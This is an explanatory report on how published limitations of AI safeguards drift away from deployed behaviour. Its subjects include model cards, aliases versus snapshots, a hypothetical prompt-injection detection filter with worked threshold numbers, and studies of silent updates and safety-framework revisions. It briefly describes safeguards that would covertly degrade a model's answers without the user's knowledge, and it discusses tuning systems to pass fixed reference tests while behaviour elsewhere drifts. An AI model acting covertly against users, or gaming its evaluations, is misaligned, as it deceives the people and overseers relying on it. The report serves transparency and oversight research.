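# Keeping stated limitations of AI safety measures in line with how the systems behave

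## What a stated limitation is and how it stops being true

Companies that release AI models usually publish a document with each release describing how they tested the model, what it is for and how they guard against misuse. Customers and regulators rely on these documents because most of them cannot repeat the tests. But the companies keep changing their models and products, often under the same name, so a statement that was accurate at release may be wrong two months later.

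A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as training that makes a model refuse certain requests, a filter on its inputs, or a monitor that checks its actions. A *coverage claim* is a published statement about what a safeguard covers or how well it works. A *stated limitation* is a published statement about what it does not cover or where its developer knows it fails. In OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, which sort content into categories of harm, the statement that the main model accepts text and images is a coverage claim, and the statement that it does not classify audio is a stated limitation. *Documentation drift* is a growing mismatch between either kind of statement and the system it describes.

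Many stated limitations appear in a *model card*, a short document about one model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the format, suggests including the model's date and version, its out-of-scope uses and its decision thresholds. The version and thresholds matter most for checking whether a limitation is still true, because without them nobody can tell later which system the published numbers described.

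A *system card* has a wider scope and describes a whole deployed system, meaning the model together with the filters, standing instructions and tools around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that these other parts shape the risk just as much as the model does, and finds only a few cards that log failures and fixes over time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two products share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, does not have them. A statement about what "the model" will refuse could therefore be true of only one of the two products.

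Model names can cause trouble too. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, while an *alias* is a name the developer can point at successive versions, and the two can look alike. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that release, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has four entries between 5 May and 6 August for releases or updates of the snapshot behind its alias `chat-latest`.

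### A hypothetical filter

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that reads email. The developer worries about *prompt injection*, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, an email might contain invisible text telling the assistant to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. To detect such instructions, the developer builds a filter that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The filter flags the input when a weighted sum of those numbers exceeds a threshold.

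According to the filter's card, it flags 1% of harmless prompts, catches 90% of the attacks in an English test set, and does not detect attacks hidden in images. The two percentages are coverage claims. Together they give the filter's *operating point*, the shares of harmless and harmful inputs that it flags at the threshold in use. The last item, about images, is a stated limitation.

The example is invented, but similar products exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the prompt injection probes that Anthropic runs to inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them.

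To see how the percentages move, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and attacks score 3.6, with both sets of scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags about 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of attacks, matching the published rates.

### Five routes to a mismatch

**The filter changes.** If engineers lower the threshold to 1.95, the filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 2.6% of harmless prompts. One coverage claim is now too modest and the other is false. Customers may not notice the change, because the model's name stays the same. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but the guarantee does not cover the serving infrastructure, which includes the safety classifiers. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns customers that they may need to recalibrate policies that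 use the service's scores.

A developer can change the safeguard and the text together. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the card described safeguards that would work without the user's knowledge to keep the model from helping rival developers build frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz preserved the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, under which the system would quietly limit its own effectiveness, for instance by modifying the prompt. After a hostile reaction, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback to an older model, and by 11 June it had rewritten the description and logged the edit. The card was therefore out of date for two days at most, but anyone who had saved the first version now had a false description of Fable 5.

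**The model that the filter reads changes.** The filter's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so the same email gets a different score when a new snapshot replaces that model. If every score drops by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the filter catches 78% of attacks instead of 90%. False alarms also fall from 1% to about 0.2%, which is the only change users would notice.

Smaller changes than a new snapshot could have this effect. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, kept the model's name and told customers they didn't need to do anything. A filter trained on the old encoder's output would have started receiving different input that day.

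Anthropic's own figures suggest that a safeguard's value depends heavily on the model it protects. In a test of coding agents, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, with the probes off and then on. For Claude Opus 4.8 in its extended-thinking mode, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. For Mythos 5, the share fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, a reduction of about 9%. The Mythos reduction is a rough estimate because it rests on about 36 successes versus 33, each in 8,000 attempts, but it is far below 70%. A card that relied on the Opus result to claim that "our probes stop seven attacks in ten" would have badly overstated their effect on Mythos 5.

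**The inputs change** while the filter and the model stay the same. Say the filter catches only 50% of attacks in languages other than English. If attackers who once wrote only in English begin to write half their attacks in other languages, the overall catch rate falls to 70%. The card's sentence is still true, because it refers to an English test set, but readers can no longer use it to predict what the filter will catch next month. The 1% figure can mislead readers in the same way, since a customer whose staff read security newsletters full of quoted attacks may see many more false alarms.

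This can happen with little warning. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a shift in data can worsen a model's performance while processor load, memory use and other standard operational measures stay normal. Attackers also shift the data on purpose. Anthropic cautions that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it tests its models against attackers who adapt.

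**The safeguard is present on one product surface and absent on another.** A surface is a place where people reach the model, such as a chat website, a browser extension, or the API that other companies' software calls. If the developer runs the filter in its email assistant but not on the API, the 90% figure holds for the assistant, and the filter catches nothing on the API. This mismatch can exist from the start. It becomes drift when the developer launches a new product without the filter and doesn't update the card.

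Differences between surfaces can be large. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in 69% of conversations on the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), and in 90% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic supplies such instructions. Both figures are give or take 9 points, and neither includes the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports results without production safeguards for its main tests of safety categories and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Both companies state these conditions, but a reader who copies a percentage without its condition recreates the mismatch.

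Editing a document can make a stated limitation inaccurate even when the system hasn't changed. An editor tidying the filter's card might shorten "catches 90% of the attacks in an English test set" to "catches 90% of attacks". The new claim is far broader than the evidence for it.

Edits can also correct a text. In February 2026 Anthropic changed a commitment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it applied to "all future frontier models" above a certain capability rather than "all future models". According to the change log, the new wording matches the promise in an earlier card. Even so, adding "frontier" narrowed the sentence that readers had seen for some days. Developers may also publish updates separately from the original document. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda as separate documents, including an update to the GPT-6 Luna card dated 29 October 2026,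 so a reader who keeps only the original card can miss a published correction.

### Two directions of staleness

A stated limitation can become too pessimistic as the system improves. Suppose the developer retrains the filter to read images but forgets to update the card. A hospital that blocks image attachments because of the warning will keep blocking them, which inconveniences its staff, even though it has less and less reason to do so.

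OpenAI's moderation service changed in this way. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a model that accepts images as well as text and is more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. After the upgrade, a customer's internal note that the service was weak in other languages would have overstated the problem. But it would have been a mistake to delete an old warning about images entirely, because several categories, including harassment and hate, still work only on text. When a customer sends an image alone, the model returns a score of 0 for those categories, which looks the same as a clean result.

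Leaving out a new limitation is more dangerous than continuing to list one that has been fixed. Suppose the developer adds voice messages to the email assistant, but the filter can't examine audio and the card still lists only images as a gap. Every sentence on the card is true, but readers naturally assume that a list of known gaps is complete. Omissions are also harder to find than obsolete warnings. Anyone can test the warning about images by sending the filter an attack hidden in one, but testers don't know where to start looking for a gap the card doesn't mention.

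### Drift and initial error

Some claims were false when they were published, rather than becoming false through drift as the system changed. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected a passage in the Fable 5 card describing a change in how it graded one test, because the runs behind the published scores had not yet incorporated that change. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described a test as having a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), but the test had given the model an unlimited budget. The correction came six days after publication.

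Other claims are too vague to be usefully true or false. Anthropic writes that it runs its probes "across many of our products", and no test of a single product could refute that. The same card makes the checkable claim that every instance of Claude Cowork, a product that can operate a web browser, uses the probes. A claim has to be checkable for anyone to detect when it stops being true.

Drift and initial errors require different checks. A developer who reruns the same test after every update and compares each result with the last will catch drift, but will miss a limitation that was wrong when it was published, because the old and new results both disagree with it in the same way. To catch that error, the developer has to compare the results with the published sentence.

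It is often difficult to tell afterward whether a statement was wrong from the start or became wrong through drift. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments. Such a gap could come from drift, an initial mistake or a different mix of inputs. Only a test of the original snapshot, or a dated record of one, would show which. Conflicting numbers from the same developer don't necessarily mean there was an error either. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it continually iterates on its models, so scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards.

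### What each kind of evidence can observe

Surveys of documentation examine only the text. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 model cards and sorted the topics in their limitations sections. Such a survey could show that the filter's card mentions images, but not whether the filter still misses them. Comparing successive versions of a company's safety policies similarly shows which promises changed, but not whether they match how the systems behave.

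Repeated tests of a deployed model can show changes in its behaviour. Running the same attacks in March and September would reveal a fall from 90% to 78%, but an outsider could seldom tell whether the filter or the model had changed. Developers are better placed to know the cause and sometimes publish it, but they choose what to disclose. In a controlled experiment, researchers replace one component and keep the rest fixed, so they can identify what caused the fall in the setting they built. Testing a system against the claims in its own card can reveal both claims that were wrong from the start and claims that have stopped being true, if they are specific enough to test.

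Inside a company, engineers can rerun regression tests after each change to check whether earlier behaviour still holds. They can check the tests themselves with mutation testing, which means deliberately damaging a copy of the system to see whether the tests fail. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can record which claims rest on which results, so that engineers who move the filter's threshold know which claims to recheck.

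## What surveys of model cards and provider documentation find

Most surveys of AI documentation draw on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Each model has a repository that normally holds the weights, configuration files and a README file that serves as the model card. The site keeps a history of changes to each repository, so researchers can count how often developers replace the weights and how often they edit the card. Companies that offer a model only through an API publish no such history, so researchers have to rely on the companies' documents and what they can learn by using the API.

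### How many cards state limitations

In October 2022, most models on Hugging Face had no stated limitations. *What's documented in AI?* found cards for 32,111 of 74,970 models (43%), and 17.4% of those cards had a limitations section, so about one model in thirteen had one. These sections were more common for popular models, appearing in 39% of the top 100 cards.

Many of these limitations sections contained little information about the model. In the top 100 cards, 89% of them included disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". These disclaimers limit what the developer will take responsibility for, so no later change to the model can make them false. Across all the cards, only 27% of limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, such as the longest input it accepts. Statements about those limits can go out of date, and only about 2% of all the models on the site had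 one.

Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a card for 67% of 1.86 million models. Limitations sections don't seem to have spread in the same way. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool recorded technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

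The 17.4% and 16.7% figures can't be read as a flat trend because the 2022 figure is a share of cards, found by keyword search, while the 2026 figure is a share of fairly popular models, found with different software. The newer software also misses information. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because the 2022 survey found enough sections on intended uses to analyze their topics. The software can also overcount. Almost every model had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions had any real content.

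The difficulty comes partly from developers using different headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 names. Software that looks for a fixed set of headings will therefore miss some limitations that a human reader would find.

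*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 had a model card, and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how the developer tested the model or what made it fail.

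The most-downloaded models appear to have better cards than the least-downloaded, but download counts are little help in comparing the documentation of two well-known models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that rated cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000. The survey of the top 500 found no relationship between downloads and the depth of safety documentation, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation. These results can both be right because the survey covered only popular models, whose cards varied mainly by developer.

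### Cards of derived models

Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models, such as a large company's model trained further on medical text and published under a new name. Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent model's card, or roughly half as long. About 30% of modified models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

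The study measured length, so it doesn't show how many of the missing sentences described limitations. Some may have been irrelevant to the new model, and others may be one click away on the parent model's page. Still, a reader who finds no warning on the child model's card can't tell whether the extra training fixed the problem or the developer left the warning out.

Licences show more clearly what is lost when developers derive one model from another. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models and found a change in 15% of them, usually from more restrictive to more permissive. The licence for Google's Gemma models lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to pass on the agreement too. When developers of models derived from Gemma changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such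 provisions, so the new licence no longer stated what people should not do with the model.

### How often developers change weights and cards

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, counted the file changes in the repositories of 52,227 language models. Of the 1,282,874 changes, 524,419 (41%) were to weight files and 11% were to documentation. Only 3,471 of the models, fewer than 7%, had a version number in their names.

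These figures probably overstate how often a model's card fell out of date. The study treats any change to a weight file as a potential new version. Developers often split a large model's weights across several files, so a single update can count many times, and they sometimes upload the same weights again in another format. The paper also compares the 3,471 version numbers with the 524,419 changes as if all the other changes had gone unannounced, even though 3,471 is a number of models and a developer can announce a change on the card without putting it in the model's name.

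Where names did carry version numbers, the numbers weren't very informative. Releases with whole numbers such as "v2" averaged 31 changes, and releases such as "v1.1" averaged 10. But Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference in the kinds of change, so a user can't infer from "v2" that the limitations need rereading.

Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) report a more reassuring result in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* They looked at over 2.5 million commits (saved sets of changes) in 380,000 repositories and found that updates to a weight file frequently came with a change to the README. They take this as a sign that developers revise the documentation when they revise the model.

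There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, the researchers' counts seem to include the creation of files as well as later edits. They report 381,570 edits to a housekeeping file called `.gitattributes`, almost exactly one per repository, and 224,789 edits to READMEs, fewer than one per repository. Many of the joint changes may therefore date from when a developer first uploaded the model and wrote its card. Second, the researchers didn't compare the wording of READMEs before and after a change. When they used a language model to sort 235,128 commits by type, they left out the README text because it added length and, in their view, little useful information. One commit they give as an example of a documentation change only adds a citation.

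Castaño and colleagues' data on timing suggest that documentation often comes later. Changes to user-facing documentation made up about 40% of the commits that followed a gap of more than a week, a higher share than after shorter gaps. They suggest that developers write documentation after reflecting on their work or before a major release. If so, a card could be out of date for some weeks even when its developer is conscientious.

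Some developers also keep documentation in two places: GitHub, where they write their code, and Hugging Face, where they publish the finished model. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied 325 such projects in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* and found that changes on GitHub took 15.8 days on average to show up as activity on Hugging Face. The developer of one Indonesian language model updated its card and corrected model names on GitHub in July and August 2020, but did not update the Hugging Face page until 22 September. Even then the developer carried over only a few files, mainly configuration and weights, and some of the information on Hugging Face stayed out of date. For the other projects, the study records only how close together activity on the two sites fell, not whether a particular correction reached Hugging Face.

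### What edit histories cannot show

The ratio of four weight changes to one documentation change doesn't measure how often stated limitations become false. The developer of the hypothetical email filter could retrain it fifty times to catch more attacks in text without making the card's warning about images any less accurate. A card can also be inaccurate after an edit, since the edit may only have fixed a typo.

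Mamirov and colleagues write that documentation "often does not evolve as models evolve", and that major updates to capabilities or safety rarely lead to new documentation. They may well be right, but they scored how complete the documents were at a single point in time and didn't follow any through an update.

To measure how often stated limitations stop being true, researchers would have to pick out individual limitation statements, find the date each one first appeared, and test it against the model of that date and every later version. No published study appears to have done this. Hugging Face would be a good place to try, because a repository's history can preserve old weights alongside old cards. The researchers would need enough statements that are specific enough to test, and the surveys suggest that these are scarce. They would also need to run many old models, which takes far more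 computation than counting commits.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Outsiders know even less about models that a company serves through its own API, because they can't inspect the weights or see when they change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much these companies disclose about changes after release. It defines a *silent update* as a change in a system or its behaviour that the company doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. The change could be to the model's weights, a filter, the standing instructions, or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

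Abraham and Bucknall asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety test to the system customers are using. They call this connection a *chain of custody*, after the records that show a piece of evidence in court is the same item the police collected. They did not try to catch companies making silent updates.

The scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions, on matters such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the traceability of safety tests. Four further questions apply to seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

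One rater did all the scoring under rules fixed beforehand, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and backed each score with a quoted passage, its source and the date of access. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. The other author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar cases were scored consistently. This check is weaker than having a second person score everything independently, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't report how often two raters would agree.

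The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, although Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study, which made some questions hard to check. Cohere scored 22 but had the highest percentage, because the questions comparing a company's chatbot with its API didn't apply to it. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

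| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
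| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |
| Allows benchmarking under its terms of service | 3 |

Most of these companies test their models for safety and publish the results, so a lack of testing doesn't explain the low scores. The companies leave out the information needed to tell which served system the results apply to.

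Anthropic is the one company that partly meets the standard for naming what it evaluated. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and its newer model identifiers each refer to one fixed snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities the card reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed, so those scores don't describe the model customers receive. The naming is confusing even for specialists. Abraham and Bucknall at one point list the snapshot `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias.

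The scorecard's next criterion is whether someone can use public information to match the model on the API to a published safety evaluation. On a generous reading, Anthropic comes close, since a customer can call a fixed identifier and find the model card for it. Abraham and Bucknall also require that an outsider be able to verify that the weights, filters and standing instructions behind the identifier are the ones the company tested. No company in the sample offered a way to check this, so customers have to take the company's word for it.

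The zero for content policies seems less serious. These policies mainly tell customers what they may not do with the service, and a company has good reason to apply the same rules to all its models. But it means an outsider can't work out which version of the policy was in force when a model was tested.

Chatbot versions are harder to trace than API versions. Of the seven companies that run both, none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A regulator who tests a chatbot therefore can't assume that the results apply to the API that a hospital or bank has built into its software.

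A low score reflects what outsiders can see, and a company may keep excellent unpublished records. The scorecard can also go out of date, since many of the documents it cites were accessed in May 2026 and companies change their documentation.

### Three cases

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that safety scores can be hard to check even when a company publishes a lot. The GPT-5 system card, about forty pages long, gives scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. If an auditor ran a similar test on the most likely snapshot and got a worse result, they couldn't tell whether the system's behavior had changed, the original score was wrong, or they had tested the wrong snapshot. OpenAI's terms also restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which might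 discourage some auditors from running the test at all.

An alias can make an evaluation out of date even when the provider documents its releases. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Over nineteen months, its release notes list ten releases under that name. A customer who evaluated `deepseek-chat` at the start and never changed their code would have ended up with a very different model. Because DeepSeek documented the releases, an attentive customer could have known when to retest, and a documented release isn't a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

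The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API doesn't, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may refuse a request in one place and answer it in the other. Hosts may also use *quantization*, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and can alter its answers. Together AI states the precision it uses for each model, but the other six hosts don't. Hosts can also keep listing old versions after the developer withdraws them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

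Replicate, another host, comes closest to solving the identification problem. It labels each version of a model with a *content hash*, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing even one bit of a file changes the hash, so an updated model can't be mistaken for the version a researcher tested. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the hash can later call exactly the same version.

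Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could tie their evaluations to fixed versions if they chose to. Replicate does show that the labelling is practical, but someone who only calls the API still has to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies. The hash also covers only the files that went into it, so a filter running on a separate server could change while the hash stayed the same. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic would have to hash its filters, standing instructions and routing rules as well, and issue a new identifier every time it adjusted any of them. That would inconvenience customers who want a stable name, although the company could offer an alias alongside the identifier.

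### Contract terms that restrict benchmarking

If companies don't provide a way to verify their claims, outsiders could run their own tests and compare the results with the card, but the terms of service may restrict this. Cohere forbids using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", despite having the highest percentage on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

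The scorecard counts both kinds of clause as restrictions, which gives a total of six companies out of nine. This reading is cautious, since a university group that tests refusals isn't obviously building a competing product. But a clause can discourage research even if the company never enforces it, because researchers who lose access can't finish their study. Abraham and Bucknall, citing press reports, write that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and that benchmarking was among the reported concerns.

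One recommendation is a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. The proposal would protect academic testers but leave out commercial customers, who often have the strongest reason to check whether a safeguard still works.

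### Triggers for disclosure and retesting

AI rules often require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define either word precisely. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these terms with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence.

Capability triggers would require a full new safety evaluation when a model's score on a set of benchmarks shifts by more than a fixed amount, when its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or when it gains a dangerous capability.

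Drift triggers would require the company to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts, sent at intervals, had changed enough. Such a change could set off the trigger even if no benchmark score had moved much.

**Component triggers** would require the company to log and disclose, within a set time, any change to a part of the system around the model, such as a filter, the standing instructions or the routing rules. This would apply even if no one had noticed a difference in behaviour.

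In the email filter example, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.95 would set off a component trigger. Customers would learn when the filter had changed and could check whether false alarms had risen. If the developer replaced the underlying model and the new one refused far fewer harmful requests, the capability trigger would require a new evaluation. A new model that refused as often as before but phrased its answers quite differently might set off only the drift trigger.

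Component triggers would fill the largest gap in current practice, because most rules apply to the model, while many changes are made to the components around it, such as filters. They are the hardest to enforce, because outsiders would depend on the company to report each change. A company that adjusts its filters every day would also produce so many notices that customers might stop reading them.

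The other two kinds of trigger depend on thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They acknowledge that with any fixed threshold, a company could tune its system to perform well on the reference tests while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Suppose a rule required a new evaluation whenever the email filter's catch rate on an English test set fell by five points. The developer could hold that rate at 90% while the rate in other languages fell from 50% to 30%, and no new evaluation would be required. If the rule compared each version only with the one before, the developer could also make five updates that each lowered the English rate by four points, taking it from 90% to 70% without triggering a new evaluation.

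Comparing every new version with the one described in the card would deal with the gradual decline. For tests that companies learn to pass, Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. A company that fails a secret test may also not learn enough to correct its card. Companies are likely to resist the scheme because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to change a product without telling anyone.

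## How safety frameworks change between versions, and what the law requires

Large AI developers also publish *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. In a typical framework, the company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises to test for them. It also commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold.

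Unlike a model card, a framework consists mostly of promises, and it drifts when the developer rewrites them while readers still rely on the old ones. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email filter promises to test it in twenty languages before every release, and a later version of the framework refers only to "major languages". The filter still catches as many attacks as before, but the developer may now skip the test that would have revealed a weakness in Thai, and the weakness would then be missing from the next model card.

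Vague wording makes such changes hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues also warned that without changelogs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework for good reasons or weakening it.

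### The silent revision rate

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for unannounced changes to developers' commitments, whereas Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard dealt with unannounced changes to systems. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of twelve developers, along with anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven of the twelve had released more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. Zhu counted anything a company stated it would do as a commitment, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

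Zhu counted a change as *material* if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how binding it is, how much the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength isn't. Zhu then classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change is *announced* if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but leaves out the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* otherwise.

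Microsoft only partly announced a change to its framework. The company used to promise a discussion every six months of how the framework might need improving, and it now promises one at least every twelve months. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", tells readers that the schedule changed, but not that Microsoft halved the minimum number of discussions.

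The silent revision rate has two forms, depending on how one treats partial announcements:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework between the 2023 beta and version 2 in 2025. The changelog and announcement covered 18 of them fully, 14 partially and 10 not at all. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially covered ones, is therefore 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24% (10 of 42).

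One announced change lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The changelog's twelve items omit other changes, including a footnote relevant to whether OpenAI will retest a modified model. Under that footnote, if a model is below OpenAI's "High" risk threshold, versions made from it by fine-tuning, quantization or distillation (training a smaller model on its outputs) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

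Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. xAI made the other four and published no account of them, so Zhu left them out of the rate. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

The 151 new commitments among the 392 changes don't explain the result, because the strict rate is still 66% without them. Failing to announce a new commitment also does readers little harm. The unit of counting matters more. When Zhu grouped the changes by document section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

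The coding is the weakest part of the study. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, decided the disputed cases. Claude models also did all the independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Two of these models coded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about how well the companies had announced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

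Despite this, the strict rate seems fairly robust. On the same sample, it was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's. The lenient rate is less robust. After Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and moved 80 changes from silent to partially announced, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It is therefore safer to conclude that companies fail to identify most changes clearly than to estimate how many they leave out altogether.

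### Strengthened and weakened commitments

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu classed 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakening the commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. The 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which count as weakenings under the coding rules. Excluding these mixed changes, the share is 70%.

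Some of these classifications are debatable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive new assessment when a model became notably more capable, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods), or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 has neither trigger. Instead, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Zhu codes this as a weakening because a sudden jump in capability no longer forces an assessment. But a fixed schedule could produce more assessments than the old rule did, and outsiders can check it more easily.

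Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but when they did mention a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it.

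Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework made one of its thresholds for models that speed up AI research narrower and less precise, although DeepMind's announcement described its capability definitions as "sharpened". The threshold had applied to a model that "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. It now requires that the model "has been used" in this way, so it no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so. It also compares progress with "historical rates", without giving a number or a base period.

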